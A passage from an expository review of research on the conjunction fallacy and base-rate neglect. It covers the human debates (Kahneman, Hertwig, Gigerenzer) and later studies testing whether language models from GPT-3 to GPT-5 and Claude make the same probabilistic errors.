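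The first experiment supported Kahneman, and even "who are" produced an effect, which he had not predicted. Participants had also estimated the number of high school teachers, a filler question meant only to disguise the purpose. Hertwig suggested removing it, and in the second experiment the effect disappeared for both clear phrases. Kahneman then suggested five fillers and a ranking task, and the effect came back. The table gives the average estimates for Linda, with asterisks marking those significantly higher than the estimate for bank tellers.

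| Description | One filler | No filler | Five fillers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| Bank tellers "and" feminists | 39.9* | 30.4* | 26.4* |
| Bank tellers "and are" feminists | 40.2* | 21.8 | 22.8* |
| Bank tellers "who are" feminists | 34.6* | 23.1 | not tested |

Nobody had predicted that a filler would matter. Both sides later agreed that it leads people to compare categories, and that this comparison makes the effect more likely. In the first experiment, about two thirds of participants gave estimates that added up to exactly 100, as if every woman had to belong to one category or the other, although the instructions did not require this.

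They still disagreed about how the comparison affects people's judgments. Kahneman argued that it encourages people to picture a typical feminist bank teller, whereas a single question makes them read the words carefully. Hertwig pointed out that the five fillers had lowered the estimate for bank tellers and left the estimate for the "and are" combination almost unchanged, so an experimenter could create or remove the effect by choosing fillers. Hertwig conceded that the ambiguity of "and" was only one factor, and Kahneman conceded that the experiments had found conditions in which people do not judge by representativeness. Kahneman proposed testing his explanation by repeating the second experiment with distracted participants, who should make the error again if he was right.

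Later evidence has gone against the explanation that people make the error because "and" is ambiguous. Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues found no support for it in the replication described earlier, *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*. Katya Tentori, Nicolao Bonini and Daniel Osherson tested how people understood the word. Most understood it as the conjunction rule requires, and many of those people still made the error. The third objection survives only as the finding that counting greatly reduces conjunction errors when people judge both groups side by side.

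### Natural frequencies and ecological rationality

For base rates, Gigerenzer had a theory of why counts should help. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, used a problem about breast cancer screening. One percent of the women screened have cancer. The test is positive for 80 percent of women with cancer and for 9.6 percent of women without it. Bayes's rule gives the probability that a woman with a positive test has cancer:

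(0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) = 0.078

In an earlier study of such a problem, 95 of 100 physicians had put the figure between 70 and 80 percent.

A physician who cannot read might have seen 1,000 people. Ten had a certain disease, and 8 of those showed a symptom. Of the other 990, 95 showed it too. The probability that the next person with the symptom has the disease is 8 / (8 + 95), again 0.078. Counts of cases as someone would meet them are called natural frequencies. The physician can ignore the base rate because the count of 8 already reflects how rare the disease is. This would not work with counts from a study that recruited 100 sick and 100 healthy people, because the researchers would have set the base rate themselves.

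Gigerenzer and Hoffrage argued that minds evolved to handle counts gathered by experience, and that testing people with percentages is like feeding Roman numerals to a pocket calculator and concluding that it cannot multiply. When problems were stated in counts, their participants reached up to half of their answers by Bayesian reasoning. Gigerenzer had also reported Leda Cosmides and John Tooby's finding that 76 percent of Stanford students solved a similar medical problem stated in counts. The average across studies is much lower, according to a meta-analysis cited by Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018) in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*. In it, 24 percent of people solved such problems with natural frequencies and 4 percent with probabilities. Many of those who failed had turned the counts back into probabilities before calculating. *On the Supposed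 Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* reports that 21 percent of 160 gynaecologists solved the screening problem at first, and 87 percent did after learning to translate probabilities into natural frequencies.

It is well established that counts help people solve these problems, but not that evolution explains why. Kahneman and Tversky explained the benefit as they did for conjunctions, by saying that counts show which group lies inside which. Sirota, Juanchich and Hagmayer compared the two explanations in *Ecological rationality or nested sets* and found that differences in how people think predict who solves the problems. This fits Kahneman and Tversky's explanation better, because an automatic, evolved ability should work much the same in everyone.

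The argument about formats belongs to a larger programme that Gigerenzer calls ecological rationality, which judges a simple strategy by how well it works in the environment it suits, not by whether it obeys a rule of logic. Gigerenzer described how someone might decide whether Heidelberg or Bonn has more inhabitants. The person goes through a list of clues, starting with the most reliable, and stops at the first one that tells the two cities apart. Having a team in the top football league is a very reliable clue. When only one of two German cities with over 100,000 inhabitants has a team, that city is the larger more than 90 percent of the time. Neither Heidelberg nor Bonn had a team, so the person moves on to other clues, finds that Bonn was then the capital, and chooses Bonn. Their confidence in the answer equals the reliability of the clue that decided it.

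This model predicts that people asked how many of the last 50 questions they got right will draw on other clues, such as their past results in similar tests. In one experiment, participants were on average 67 percent confident in their individual answers and got 52 percent right, but their estimates of their own score were almost exact. Kahneman and Tversky replied that people can also misjudge their own scores, often by guessing too low, and that they were still overconfident in single answers in experiments with slightly harder questions picked at random.

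Ecological rationality and representativeness are more compatible than the tone of the debate suggests. Judging by resemblance works well where typical things are also common, but it can give wrong answers where they aren't. Kahneman and Tversky had said from the start that the shortcuts they described were often useful.

### Is representativeness an explanation?

Gigerenzer thought the most serious failing of the approach was that it offered single words as explanations. It attributed neglect of base rates to representativeness, and too much weight on base rates to "anchoring", the tendency to stay close to a starting number. A theory that can explain either result after the fact does not predict which one will occur. He also argued that explaining base-rate neglect by representativeness merely repeats the finding. How well a description resembles an engineer is roughly how probable that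 description would be for an engineer, so to say that people judge by resemblance is only to say that they use the description and neglect the base rate, which the experiment had already shown.

Kahneman and Tversky answered that resemblance does not need to be defined in advance, because experimenters can measure it by asking a separate group of people to judge it. That group's rankings could have differed from the rankings by probability. They added that the principles of Gestalt psychology, such as the rule that people see similar shapes as belonging together, had outlasted early attempts to model them precisely.

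The charge that representativeness only restates what it is meant to explain is fair for the engineer–lawyer problem, where Kahneman and Tversky had no separate measure of resemblance, but not for Tom W. and Linda, where they did. They also used representativeness to predict, correctly, that errors would remain in questions about counts when different people judged the two groups. The objection that has held up best is that representativeness does not specify in advance when a base rate or a logical rule will override resemblance. Because of this gap, the 2001 finding about fillers came as a surprise.

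Two later theories are more exact. Katya Tentori, Vincenzo Crupi and Selena Russo proposed in 2013 that people respond to inductive confirmation, meaning how much the evidence raises the probability of a hypothesis. One simple measure is

confirmation = P(hypothesis given the evidence) − P(hypothesis)

Suppose Linda's description raises the probability that she is a feminist from 0.2 to 0.8. The confirmation is the increase, 0.6. The probability that she owns an umbrella may be 0.9 with or without the description, so the confirmation for that detail is zero. The theory predicts that adding "feminist" will cause errors and adding "owns an umbrella" will not, even though owning an umbrella is more probable. In a test of this prediction, the person described had a degree in violin performance. Participants tended to rate "expert mountaineer who gives music lessons" above "expert mountaineer",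 but few rated "expert mountaineer who owns an umbrella" above it. The theory specifies which details mislead people, but it doesn't explain why people who are asked about probability answer about confirmation instead.

Fintan Costello and Paul Watts argued in 2014 that people do follow probability theory, but with random mistakes. In their model a person estimates a probability by recalling cases and counting, and misreads each case with a small probability d. The average estimate is then

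estimate = (1 − 2d) × P + d

which pulls every estimate towards one half. If 5 percent of women like Linda are bank tellers, 4 percent are feminist bank tellers and d is 0.1, the average estimates are 0.140 and 0.132. They are so close that chance will often reverse them in a single person. If combinations are slightly harder to read, so that d is 0.12 for them, the second average rises to 0.150 and most people will make the error. The model also predicts that the mistakes cancel out in the sum P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B), which probability theory sets at zero. In their experiments people's estimates did average close to zero.

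So conjunction errors alone do not prove that people judge by resemblance instead of probability. But noise can reverse the order of two probabilities only when they are close, and the violin case counts against noise as the full explanation. More people own umbrellas than give music lessons, so mountaineers who own umbrellas are the larger group and closer in number to all mountaineers. Noise should therefore have produced more errors for them than for mountaineers who give music lessons.

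## Do language models commit the conjunction fallacy?

Language models from before 2025 often committed the conjunction fallacy, and in one experiment ChatGPT did so more often than people. Newer models commit it much less often than people. But the studies do not all count the same thing as an error, so the improvement is hard to measure by comparing their percentages.

### Results from before 2025

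These results come from models that developers have since replaced, but researchers still cite them when asking whether language models reason like people.

Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, gave GPT-3 the description of Linda and three statements to choose from. Two were the usual "bank teller" and "bank teller and active in the feminist movement". The third said that Linda belonged to the NRA, the American gun lobby, which is neither the correct answer nor a common human one. GPT-3 chose the feminist bank teller. The temperature was zero, so this is a single answer to a single prompt.

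Linda was one of twelve classic problems in the study, and GPT-3's answer to each was either correct or a typical human mistake. Binz and Schulz did not conclude that GPT-3 reasoned like a person, because the problems were probably in its training data and small changes to them produced answers that no attentive person would give. For example, one problem describes a city in which 85 percent of the cabs are green and 15 percent are blue. When Binz and Schulz asked how likely it was that a cab in an accident was black, GPT-3 answered 20 percent.

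Suri, Slater and colleagues (2023), in *Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?*, planned to give the Linda problem to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. In early trials it consistently chose the conjunction. One of the researchers described this in a widely read social media post, and the next day ChatGPT gave the correct answer. The researchers suspected that human feedback had corrected the error, and wrote a new question.

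The new question describes a woman with long hair and a colourful coat who is reading in the corner of a café. ChatGPT had to say whether she was more likely to be an artist or an artist who likes to read. It chose the artist who likes to read in 18 of 20 trials, compared with 10 of 20 people. The samples are small, but the gap is too large to be explained by chance. The ten people who chose "artist" all explained that the other option was less likely because it added a condition. ChatGPT chose "artist" once, explaining that a woman who is reading may not like to read. The error in this question is small, because someone who reads in a café very probably likes reading, which makes the two options almost equally probable.

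Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024), in *(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, tested whether models give the same wrong answers as people. They gave seven models twelve tasks, including the Linda problem, and repeated each task ten times. They classed a wrong answer as human-like if it showed a known human bias. Every model gave fewer human-like wrong answers than other wrong answers. GPT-4 gave human-like wrong answers 4 percent of the time and other wrong answers 15 percent of the time. GPT-3.5 gave human-like wrong answers most often, at 22 percent, but gave other wrong answers 44 percent of the time.

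The paper's main finding is that models are irrational in a different way from humans. It is easy to misquote because the abstract first describes models as irrational "like humans" and only then adds this difference. The finding combines results from twelve tasks, several of which require calculation, and the totals do not show how the models went wrong on the Linda question. Some answers to that question were neither right nor wrong. For example, the largest version of Meta's Llama 2 objected that the question contained "harmful gender stereotypes" and gave no ranking.

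### The REHEAT questions

A single famous problem is weak evidence about a general tendency, so in *Will the Real Linda Please Stand up...to Large Language Models?*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2024) assembled a set of 202 questions called REHEAT. They took 49 from the psychological literature and adapted the other 153 by changing the situation. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for each of the six question types.

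| Error that the question invites | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ignoring a base rate | 32 | 34 | 23 | 19 |
| Rating "A and B" above A | 31 | 20 | 20 | 2 |
| Rating a category below one of its parts | 23 | 6 | 10 | 2 |
| Ignoring the size of a sample | 45 | 55 | 43 | 22 |
| Expecting chance to even itself out | 50 | 50 | 75 | 50 |
| Inventing a cause for a return to the average | 71 | 71 | 71 | 71 |
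| All questions | 35 | 31 | 27 | 15 |

The percentages imply 45 conjunction questions but only 4 and 7 of the last two types, so the scores for those two mean little. Wang and colleagues put human accuracy on such tasks at 10 to 50 percent, and the overall scores of all four models fall within that range.

All four models answered correctly when the conjunction question was about two events called A and B with stated probabilities. Wang and colleagues concluded that the models could apply the conjunction rule but failed to when a description suggested a different answer. They tested this by adding hints. A general hint to use statistical knowledge made little difference on the conjunction questions. GPT-4 stayed at 20 percent, Llama 2 rose to 24 and GPT-3.5 fell to 24. A specific hint that two conditions together are never more probable than one of them raised GPT-4 to 40 percent, Llama 2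 to 31 and GPT-3.5 to 36, but PaLM 2 reached only 4 percent.

The scoring makes these numbers hard to interpret. The paper's example conjunction question describes Bill, who is unimaginative and was good at mathematics, and asks for a ranking of eight statements by how much he *resembles* a typical member of each class. But the answer key is based on probability, so it requires "plays jazz" to rank above "accountant who plays jazz". GPT-4 ranked the jazz-playing accountant third and "plays jazz" sixth, which is a sensible answer to the question as written. Tversky and Kahneman used the same wording in 1983 to measure resemblance, and they did not treat such rankings as errors.

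If many of the 45 questions have this wording, REHEAT makes the models look worse than they were. The wording would also change how to interpret the effect of the hints, because a rule of probability given after a question about resemblance indicates which question the researchers want answered. A model's score could then rise without any change in how well it reasons about probability.

### Choosing a statement or estimating its probability

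The Linda, café and REHEAT questions present the competing statements together, and the model picks or ranks them. Researchers can instead ask for each statement's probability in a separate prompt and compare the numbers. The two methods can give different results for the same model.

A model that sees both "bank teller" and "feminist bank teller" might notice that the first group includes the second, or it might reproduce the published solution. It can't do either if it sees only one of the statements, as people do in a between-subjects experiment.

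Separate estimates can also break the conjunction rule by accident, because random variation can reverse the order of two probabilities that are close together, as Costello and Watts argued for people. Estimates of 4 percent for "bank teller" and 5 percent for "feminist bank teller" count as one violation, as do estimates of 5 and 40 percent. Researchers can see the size of a violation from the estimates, but not from a choice between the two statements.

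Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, used separate estimates to look for a broader kind of inconsistency. They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two sizes of Llama 2 about 24 pairs of events, such as rain and cold on a random day in England. They then combined the answers into sums that probability theory sets at zero. One of them was

P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B)

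P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) is zero because "A or B" consists of the cases of A plus the cases of B without A. Sums of the models' estimates were close to zero when they had equal numbers of added and subtracted terms, above zero when they had one more added term, as here, and further above zero when they had two more. People's estimates show the same pattern.

The pattern would arise if every estimate were pulled towards one half. For example, if the true values are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, and each estimate is 80 percent of the true value plus 0.1, the estimates are 0.34, 0.26 and 0.50. Adding the first two and subtracting the third then gives 0.10 instead of zero. Random noise in human judgment can have this effect, as can a cautious starting assumption that limited evidence only partly overrides. Zhu and Griffiths prefer the second explanation for language models but acknowledge that their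 results fit both.

The older models do resemble people in this way, and the resemblance does not depend on a stereotype, since the questions don't describe anyone's personality. But this is not the conjunction fallacy, because a pull of equal strength on every estimate leaves their order unchanged, so a conjunction would still rank below its parts. The larger models were also more consistent than the smaller ones, although none was fully consistent.

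### What the 2026 studies found

*Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) compares GPT-5, a newer model, with people on the same questions. Shortly before the 2020 presidential election, other researchers had asked Americans how likely Joe Biden or Donald Trump was to win certain states. Each person gave 78 estimates from 0 to 100, including estimates for combinations such as Biden winning both Ohio and Missouri. Imannezhad and colleagues ran GPT-5 once for each of 553 of these people, giving it the person's age, gender, education and home state.

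In the table, an estimate for "A and B" counts as a single fallacy if it is higher than the estimate for one of the two parts, and as a double fallacy if it is higher than both. An estimate for "A or B" counts as a disjunction fallacy if it is lower than the estimate for A or the estimate for B.

| | People | GPT-5 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Conjunction estimates that broke the rule | 58.5% | 18.8% |
| Share of those that were double fallacies | 37.0% | 0.5% |
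| Disjunction estimates that broke the rule | 57.5% | 18.7% |
| Average distance of P(Trump wins) + P(Biden wins) from 1 | 0.248 | 0.00004 |
| Correlation between conjunction and disjunction errors | 0.03 | 0.97 |

GPT-5 made about a third as many conjunction errors as people and almost never made a double one. Its knowledge of the 2020 election result does not explain the difference, because its share of conjunction errors fell further, to 12.9 percent, when Imannezhad and colleagues asked about the 2028 election without naming candidates.

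Many of the remaining errors could be very small. GPT-5's average estimates are a 32 percent chance of Biden winning Ohio and a 9 percent chance of him winning Missouri. A Democrat who won Missouri would almost certainly win Ohio too, so the chance of winning both should be only slightly below 9 percent, and an estimate of 10 percent would break the rule. Slight noise in the estimates can therefore produce an error here without any bias toward the conjunction.

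The near-perfect correlation between the two kinds of error has a possible explanation in arithmetic. Probability theory requires that

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

If GPT-5 answered 10 percent for both states and followed this rule, it would put the chance of at least one at 32 + 9 − 10 = 31 percent, which is one point too low because Ohio alone is at 32 percent. A conjunction error would therefore produce a disjunction error of the same size. Imannezhad and colleagues instead see a resemblance to an early model of human judgment based on quantum theory, which allows single fallacies but not double ones. They concede that the correlation could be a side effect of how rarely GPT-5 made errors.

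GPT-5 might have been less consistent on complementary outcomes, such as a Trump win and a Biden win in the same state, if it had not seen its earlier answers. It could see its seven most recent answers, and the six questions about single states came one after another, so it could subtract its estimate for Biden in Ohio from 100 to get its estimate for Trump. People also had these questions in one block and were still inconsistent, so the difference between GPT-5 and people is real.

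Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, give a reason to doubt that it would. They asked 16 models for the probability of a good outcome and, separately, for the probability that it would not happen. The two estimates from GPT-5.4, a later OpenAI model, added up to about 110 percent on average. When the scenario stated the relevant probability, all the models repeated it and the discrepancy disappeared.

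The same study tested whether five models follow the conjunction rule. In English, Google's Gemini Flash 3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 never broke it, while Claude Haiku 4.5 broke it in 5 percent of cases and Mistral Large in 10 percent. Three of the models also had low rates in nine other languages, the highest being 15 percent for Haiku in Chinese. Every rate is a multiple of 5 percent, which suggests that each is based on about 20 comparisons and that Haiku's English score may reflect a single error. Violations were rare, but Cho and Koshiyama did not test people on these questions, so we can't tell from the study how much rarer they are in models than in people.

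The models obeyed the conjunction rule, but their estimates were not consistent in general. Cho and Koshiyama also gave them series of scenarios in which the evidence for an outcome grew steadily stronger or weaker. The estimates moved the wrong way in 28 to 33 percent of the English comparisons.

In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) reports a stricter test of conjunctions, run on seven models in October 2026. Some of the questions concerned an invented claim that was true only if all of its parts were true. The model read reports about the parts from more and less reliable sources. In separate prompts, it estimated the probability of the whole claim, of one part, and of the whole claim if that part was true. The first estimate should equal the product of the other two. If a model puts the part at 0.6 and the claim given that part at 0.5, it should put the whole claim at 0.3. An answer of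 0.4 would obey the conjunction rule but still be too high, so this test can detect errors that the rule misses.

Across all question types, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 were off by an average of only 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points, respectively. Other models had larger errors on the invented claims. Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro tended to rate the whole claim too high relative to its parts, while Gemini 3.8 Flash tended to rate it too low. When the reports described reliability in words instead of numbers, Gemini's ratings were too low by the equivalent of about 8 percentage points for a probability near one half.

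If the models had all absorbed a tendency to overrate conjunctions from human writing, they should all lean high, but only Haiku and DeepSeek did. Even these two are doubtful examples. In the cases where they were most inconsistent, their direct answers about the conjunction were closer to the truth on average than the figures calculated from their other estimates, so their main mistake in those cases was in the other estimates.

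### Does a better-fitting detail cause more errors?

On the 2026 questions about elections, everyday outcomes and invented claims, newer models were fairly good at rating a conjunction as less likely than each of its parts. But none of these questions was built around a personality sketch like Linda's, so the results do not show whether the models would do as well when an added detail fits a vivid description. This matters for the comparison with people, who make more conjunction errors when the added detail fits.

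The older experiments do not settle whether the same is true of models. In the café question, ChatGPT nearly always chose the option with the detail about reading, which fitted the scene very well, but Suri and colleagues did not test a detail that fitted badly. GPT-4 ranked the statements about Bill by how well each one fitted him, but it had been asked to do so. GPT-5's error rate differed between the two sets of states and was lower when the candidates had no names. Since nobody measured how well the events fitted together, these differences can't be attributed to fit.

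*Meaningless is better* (2024), which is more relevant, reports that models reason better when meaningless strings replace the bias-inducing words in a prompt. If content caused the errors, removing it should help, so this result suggests that models err as people do. Similarly, people stop misjudging Linda when they know only her age and sex. But removing content altogether is a different test from slightly changing how well a detail fits.

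A direct test would keep the description and the statement "bank teller" the same and vary only the added detail. Some details would fit the description well, some would fit it badly, and some would be very common but unrelated to it, such as owning an umbrella. Separate ratings would measure how well each detail fits, and new descriptions would prevent the model from relying on published answers. If the model judges by resemblance, the details that fit best should cause the most errors. If it simply prefers longer statements, details of similar length should cause about the same number of errors. If the errors come from noise, owning an umbrella should cause the most, because adding it barely lowers the statement's probability.

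## Do language models ignore base rates?

The leading language models of 2024 used base rates almost perfectly in some questions and nearly ignored them in others. They did well when a prompt stated every number that Bayes's rule needs. Most also did well when the description of a person gave no clue about their profession, but the models did badly when the description fitted a stereotype. Newer models can do much harder Bayesian calculations, but the studies that show this did not use stereotypes.

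The most direct evidence comes from three tests that Li and Rui ran in July and August 2024, each giving the models less information than the last. The structured test gave the base rate and the strength of the evidence. The semi-structured test, which includes the question about Jason, gave the base rate and a description, and the model had to judge how strongly the description pointed to one profession. The unstructured test gave only a description, so the model had to supply the base rate as well.

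### When the prompt states every number

The structured test put 16 questions, most of them edited versions of published ones, to 15 models. In one, a victim is attacked at night in a city where 15 percent of people are at least 185 centimetres tall. A witness who judges height correctly 80 percent of the time reports that the attacker was that tall. The probability that the witness is right is

(0.15 × 0.80) / (0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20) = 0.41

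The five leading models averaged 96 percent correct on this question, and the small or outdated models averaged 11 percent. Li and Rui put human accuracy below 35 percent. The leading models averaged at least 93 percent on 13 of the 16 questions. Their lowest average, 39 percent, came on a question with two witnesses who disagree, but the published answer key for that question is wrong. It gives 0.41, which is the probability based on the first witness's report alone. If the two witnesses judged independently, the second one's contrary report lowers the probability to 0.23, so a model that calculated correctly was marked wrong.

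Mu, Rawat and colleagues (2025), in *Who is More Bayesian*, compared several generations of OpenAI's models with people on problems of this kind. A random device such as a die selects one of two bingo cages, which contain different known mixtures of balls. The participant sees a few balls drawn from the selected cage and has to say which cage it was. The base rate is each cage's chance of being selected. Mu and colleagues measured efficiency, which is a participant's chance of choosing correctly divided by the best possible chance. People scored above 96 percent. In one experiment, GPT-3.5 scored 12 percent lower than people, GPT-4 was about level with them and GPT-4o was 1 percent better. OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before it answers, came close to 100 percent.

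In their written answers, GPT-3.5 often left out the base rate, whereas GPT-4 generally identified the need for Bayes's rule but made mistakes in the algebra. The experiment uses bingo cages to avoid stereotypes. The economist David Grether argued in 1978 that an experimenter who describes a person in words can't control what information the reader takes from the description. The cages are therefore a clean test of Bayesian reasoning, but a model could pass it and still be misled by a personality sketch.

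### Jason and the ninefold ratio

The correct odds that Jason is a computer scientist are nine times as high with 75 computer scientists in the sample as with 25, regardless of his description. Li and Rui wrote three descriptions of him. One mentions coding and mathematical puzzles. Another describes him as creative, emotional and fond of reading and travel, which suggests the humanities. The third, uninformative description closely follows Kahneman and Tversky's description of Dick and fits both professions about equally well, so the correct probability that Jason is a computer scientist is about 0.75 with 75 computer scientists in the sample and 0.25 with 25. Four of the six models gave almost exactly those answers.

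For the two stereotyped descriptions, the ratios fell from about 9 to between 1.0 and 2.6. GPT-4o put the probability that the creative Jason was a computer scientist at 0.24 in both versions. That answer is right for the sample with 75 computer scientists only if the description is strong evidence for the humanities (a diagnostic strength of about 0.11, where 1 means no information), and right for the sample with 25 only if the description is almost no evidence (about 0.95).

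These ratios are hard to compare with human results, because the human experiments used samples of 70 and 30, for which the correct ratio is 5.44. Logarithms put both on one scale. A base rate multiplies the odds, so a model with a ratio of 3 has gone halfway to 9, since 3 × 3 = 9. In general,

share of the required change = ln(observed ratio) / ln(correct ratio)

The share is ln(1.25) / ln(9) = 0.10 for GPT-4o with the coding description, and ln(2.02) / ln(5.44) = 0.41 for people with a comparable description. The table shows Li and Rui's ratios, with the shares we calculated in brackets.

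| | Uninformative | Fits computer science | Fits humanities |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 9.00 (100%) | 1.25 (10%) | 1.04 (2%) |
| GPT-4 | 9.00 (100%) | 1.18 (8%) | 1.02 (1%) |
| Claude 3 Opus | 8.86 (99%) | 1.68 (24%) | 1.29 (12%) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.36 (84%) | 2.58 (43%) | 1.28 (11%) |
| Mistral Large | 3.00 (50%) | 1.62 (22%) | 1.00 (0%) |
| Llama 3 70B | 9.00 (100%) | 1.52 (19%) | 1.60 (21%) |
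| People (engineers and lawyers) | 2.25 (48%) | 2.02 (41%) | 1.99 (41%) |

People made a little under half of the required change whatever the description. Most of the models made nearly all of it for the uninformative description but very little for the stereotyped ones. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro matched the human share on a stereotyped description, and it did so for just one of the two. The models therefore resemble people in giving the base rate too little weight, but most of them did so mainly when the description was stereotyped.

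Li and Rui compiled the human row from older, separate experiments, using a graph in Kahneman and Tversky's 1973 article and replications listed in a 1996 review. Recent data give similar results, at least for a description that suggests an engineer. In the survey by Toubia and colleagues, the average estimate for Jack was 52 percent with 30 engineers and 68 percent with 70. That difference is 39 percent of the required change. When the same people answered again, the share was 46 percent.

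The human figure for the uninformative description, Dick, is less reliable. As Gigerenzer pointed out, people use the base rate for Dick much more when his is the first description they judge. Each model saw one description in a fresh session, which is closer to that condition than to a series of five or six sketches. The models' apparent advantage on this description may therefore come partly from the procedure.

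### One changed word

When Li and Rui asked GPT-4o to "compute" the probability instead of to "indicate" it, its two estimates for the coding Jason went from 0.78 and 0.74 to 0.95 and 0.67, and the ratio rose from 1.25 to 9.98. The new estimates also agree with each other, since both imply that such a description is about six times as common among computer scientists. Replacing "probability" with "posterior", the technical term for a probability revised in light of evidence, worked about as well.

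GPT-4o could evidently combine a base rate with a description, but it usually did not unless the wording called for a calculation. Human errors also depend on wording, but the changes that helped people in the heart-attack question made it easier to see that one group contained another. The word "compute" adds no information about the professors, but it may have made the prompt look more like a statistics exercise.

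Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, obtained a very different result with versions of four of the same models. They asked each model the original question about Jack the engineer 100 times. They classed every answer from GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B as rational, but none from Claude 3 Opus, although only 10 percent of Claude's answers matched the usual human error.

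The most likely reason for the difference is that Bini and colleagues put both base rates into one prompt, while Li and Rui showed one at a time. A model that reads the same description twice, with only the numbers swapped, has a strong hint that the numbers should change its answer. The prompt about Jack also asked the model to report whether its reasoning was intuitive or based on "analytical thinking and calculations", which could have had the same effect as "compute". Finally, Jack comes from a famous article, whereas Jason was new.

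### A description with no base rate

In the unstructured test, the models read a sketch of a graduate student, Adam, a quiet young man who is curious about plants, loves animals and enjoys puzzles. In separate sessions, they estimated the share of American graduate students in each of three fields, the probability that Adam was in each, and how similar he was to a typical student in that field. The table shows GPT-4o's average answers when the prompt listed all three fields.

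| Field | Share of students | Probability for Adam | Similarity (0 to 1) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Agricultural and veterinary science | 4% | 62% | 0.90 |
| Computer science | 13% | 24% | 0.58 |
| Business administration | 20% | 9% | 0.26 |

In all five models that Li and Rui tested, judged probability correlated positively with similarity (rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.94) and negatively with the size of the field (−0.84 to −0.90). People's judgments of Tom W. showed the same pattern. The models' results are the best evidence that they judged by resemblance, because the field that suited Adam best was also the smallest. The evidence is still limited, since each correlation is based on one description and three fields, which the models judged in different combinations.

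Whether the models were wrong about Adam depends on how informative the sketch is. Going from 4 to 62 percent is justified only if such a sketch is about 39 times as common among agricultural and veterinary students as among others. Li and Rui argue that it is hardly informative, because GPT-4o rated the sketch about equally probable for students inside and outside the field (0.75 and 0.74). But a description this detailed would fit very few students anywhere, so these ratings can't be real frequencies. The ratings for students inside each field also rose and fell with similarity, so the models may have been judging similarity here too. A love of animals is surely more common among future vets, so some increase from 4 percent is reasonable. An increase that requires a factor of 39 looks excessive. The test doesn't prove that it is, but it does show that GPT-4o's separate answers can't all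 be right.

Changing the wording helped much less with Adam than with Jason. Li and Rui tried four increasingly explicit instructions on GPT-4o. It calculated step by step only with the last, which told it to estimate each term in Bayes's rule before combining them. The probability for agricultural and veterinary science fell from 62 to 39 percent, still the highest of the three. In these calculations, GPT-4o put the field's share of students at 10 to 30 percent, although it had answered 2 to 4 percent when asked about the share alone. A model can therefore apply Bayes's rule and still answer poorly because it starts from the wrong base rate.

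### Stereotypes of parties and occupations

A stereotype can distort a judgment without any sketch of an individual. Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models Through Representative Heuristics*, studied what models believe about Republicans and Democrats in the United States. They used a definition from the economist Pedro Bordalo and colleagues, on which an attribute represents a group to the extent that it is more common there than in a comparison group:

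representativeness = P(attribute | group) / P(attribute | comparison group)

About 10 percent of people of Irish descent have red hair, compared with less than 2 percent of people worldwide. The ratio is over 5, so red hair is representative of the Irish even though most of them don't have it. Someone who confuses this ratio with the frequency of red hair among the Irish will greatly overestimate how many have it. That person would be overlooking how common an attribute is within a group, whereas the models in the Jason question gave too little weight to the size of each profession.

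Jeoung and colleagues took ten questions from a long-running American election survey, most of which ask people to place themselves on a scale from 1 to 7. On health insurance, for example, 1 means a government plan and 7 means private insurance. Other questions ask where the parties stand, and the researchers put these to six models. They then estimated how far each answer exaggerated the real difference between the parties' supporters, using

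predicted Republican average = actual Republican average + γ × (actual Republican average − actual Democratic average)

If the actual averages are 4.5 and 3.5, a γ of zero gives the correct prediction of 4.5. The human respondents had an average γ of 0.44, which would give 4.9. GPT-4 had a γ of 0.89, which would give 5.4, and GPT-3.5 and Gemini both had 1.66, which would give 6.2. All six models exaggerated more than people on average, although the results varied widely between questions.

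Some of this exaggeration may not be an error. Survey respondents gave their own positions, but models and human predictors estimated the party's position, and a party's politicians can hold more extreme positions than its voters. This doesn't affect the comparison between models and human predictors, since both answered the same question. The evidence that representativeness causes the exaggeration is weaker than the evidence that the exaggeration exists. Jeoung and colleagues tested whether predictions became more extreme as a party's most distinctive answers became more distinctive, and found this effect in GPT-4 for Democrats but not for Republicans.

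They also tried warning the models about the error. To score stereotyping, they took a party's most distinctive answer and divided its distinctiveness in the model's replies by how common it really is. The warning cut GPT-4's score from 115 to 27, close to the 18 they calculated from the survey. But it raised the score of Llama 3 8B, which had started below the survey's score.

Occupational stereotypes involve a real base rate, such as the share of doctors who are men. Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, told GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet that a man and a woman worked at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. GPT-4o's median probability that the man was the doctor was 0.73, and Claude's was about 0.67. Vitali and Banaji then told the models that one of the two had performed surgery, and the models revised their estimates.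 The models also estimated how many doctors and nurses perform surgery.

Vitali and Banaji conclude that both models, like people, came close to following Bayes's rule. But the test can't show whether the models gave the base rate enough weight, because in at least 99 percent of trials they answered that no nurses perform surgery. If no nurses do, the person who performed the surgery is certain to be the doctor, whether the base rate is 0.5 or 0.9. People allowed that a few nurses might perform surgery, so the base rate still affected the correct probability in their case.

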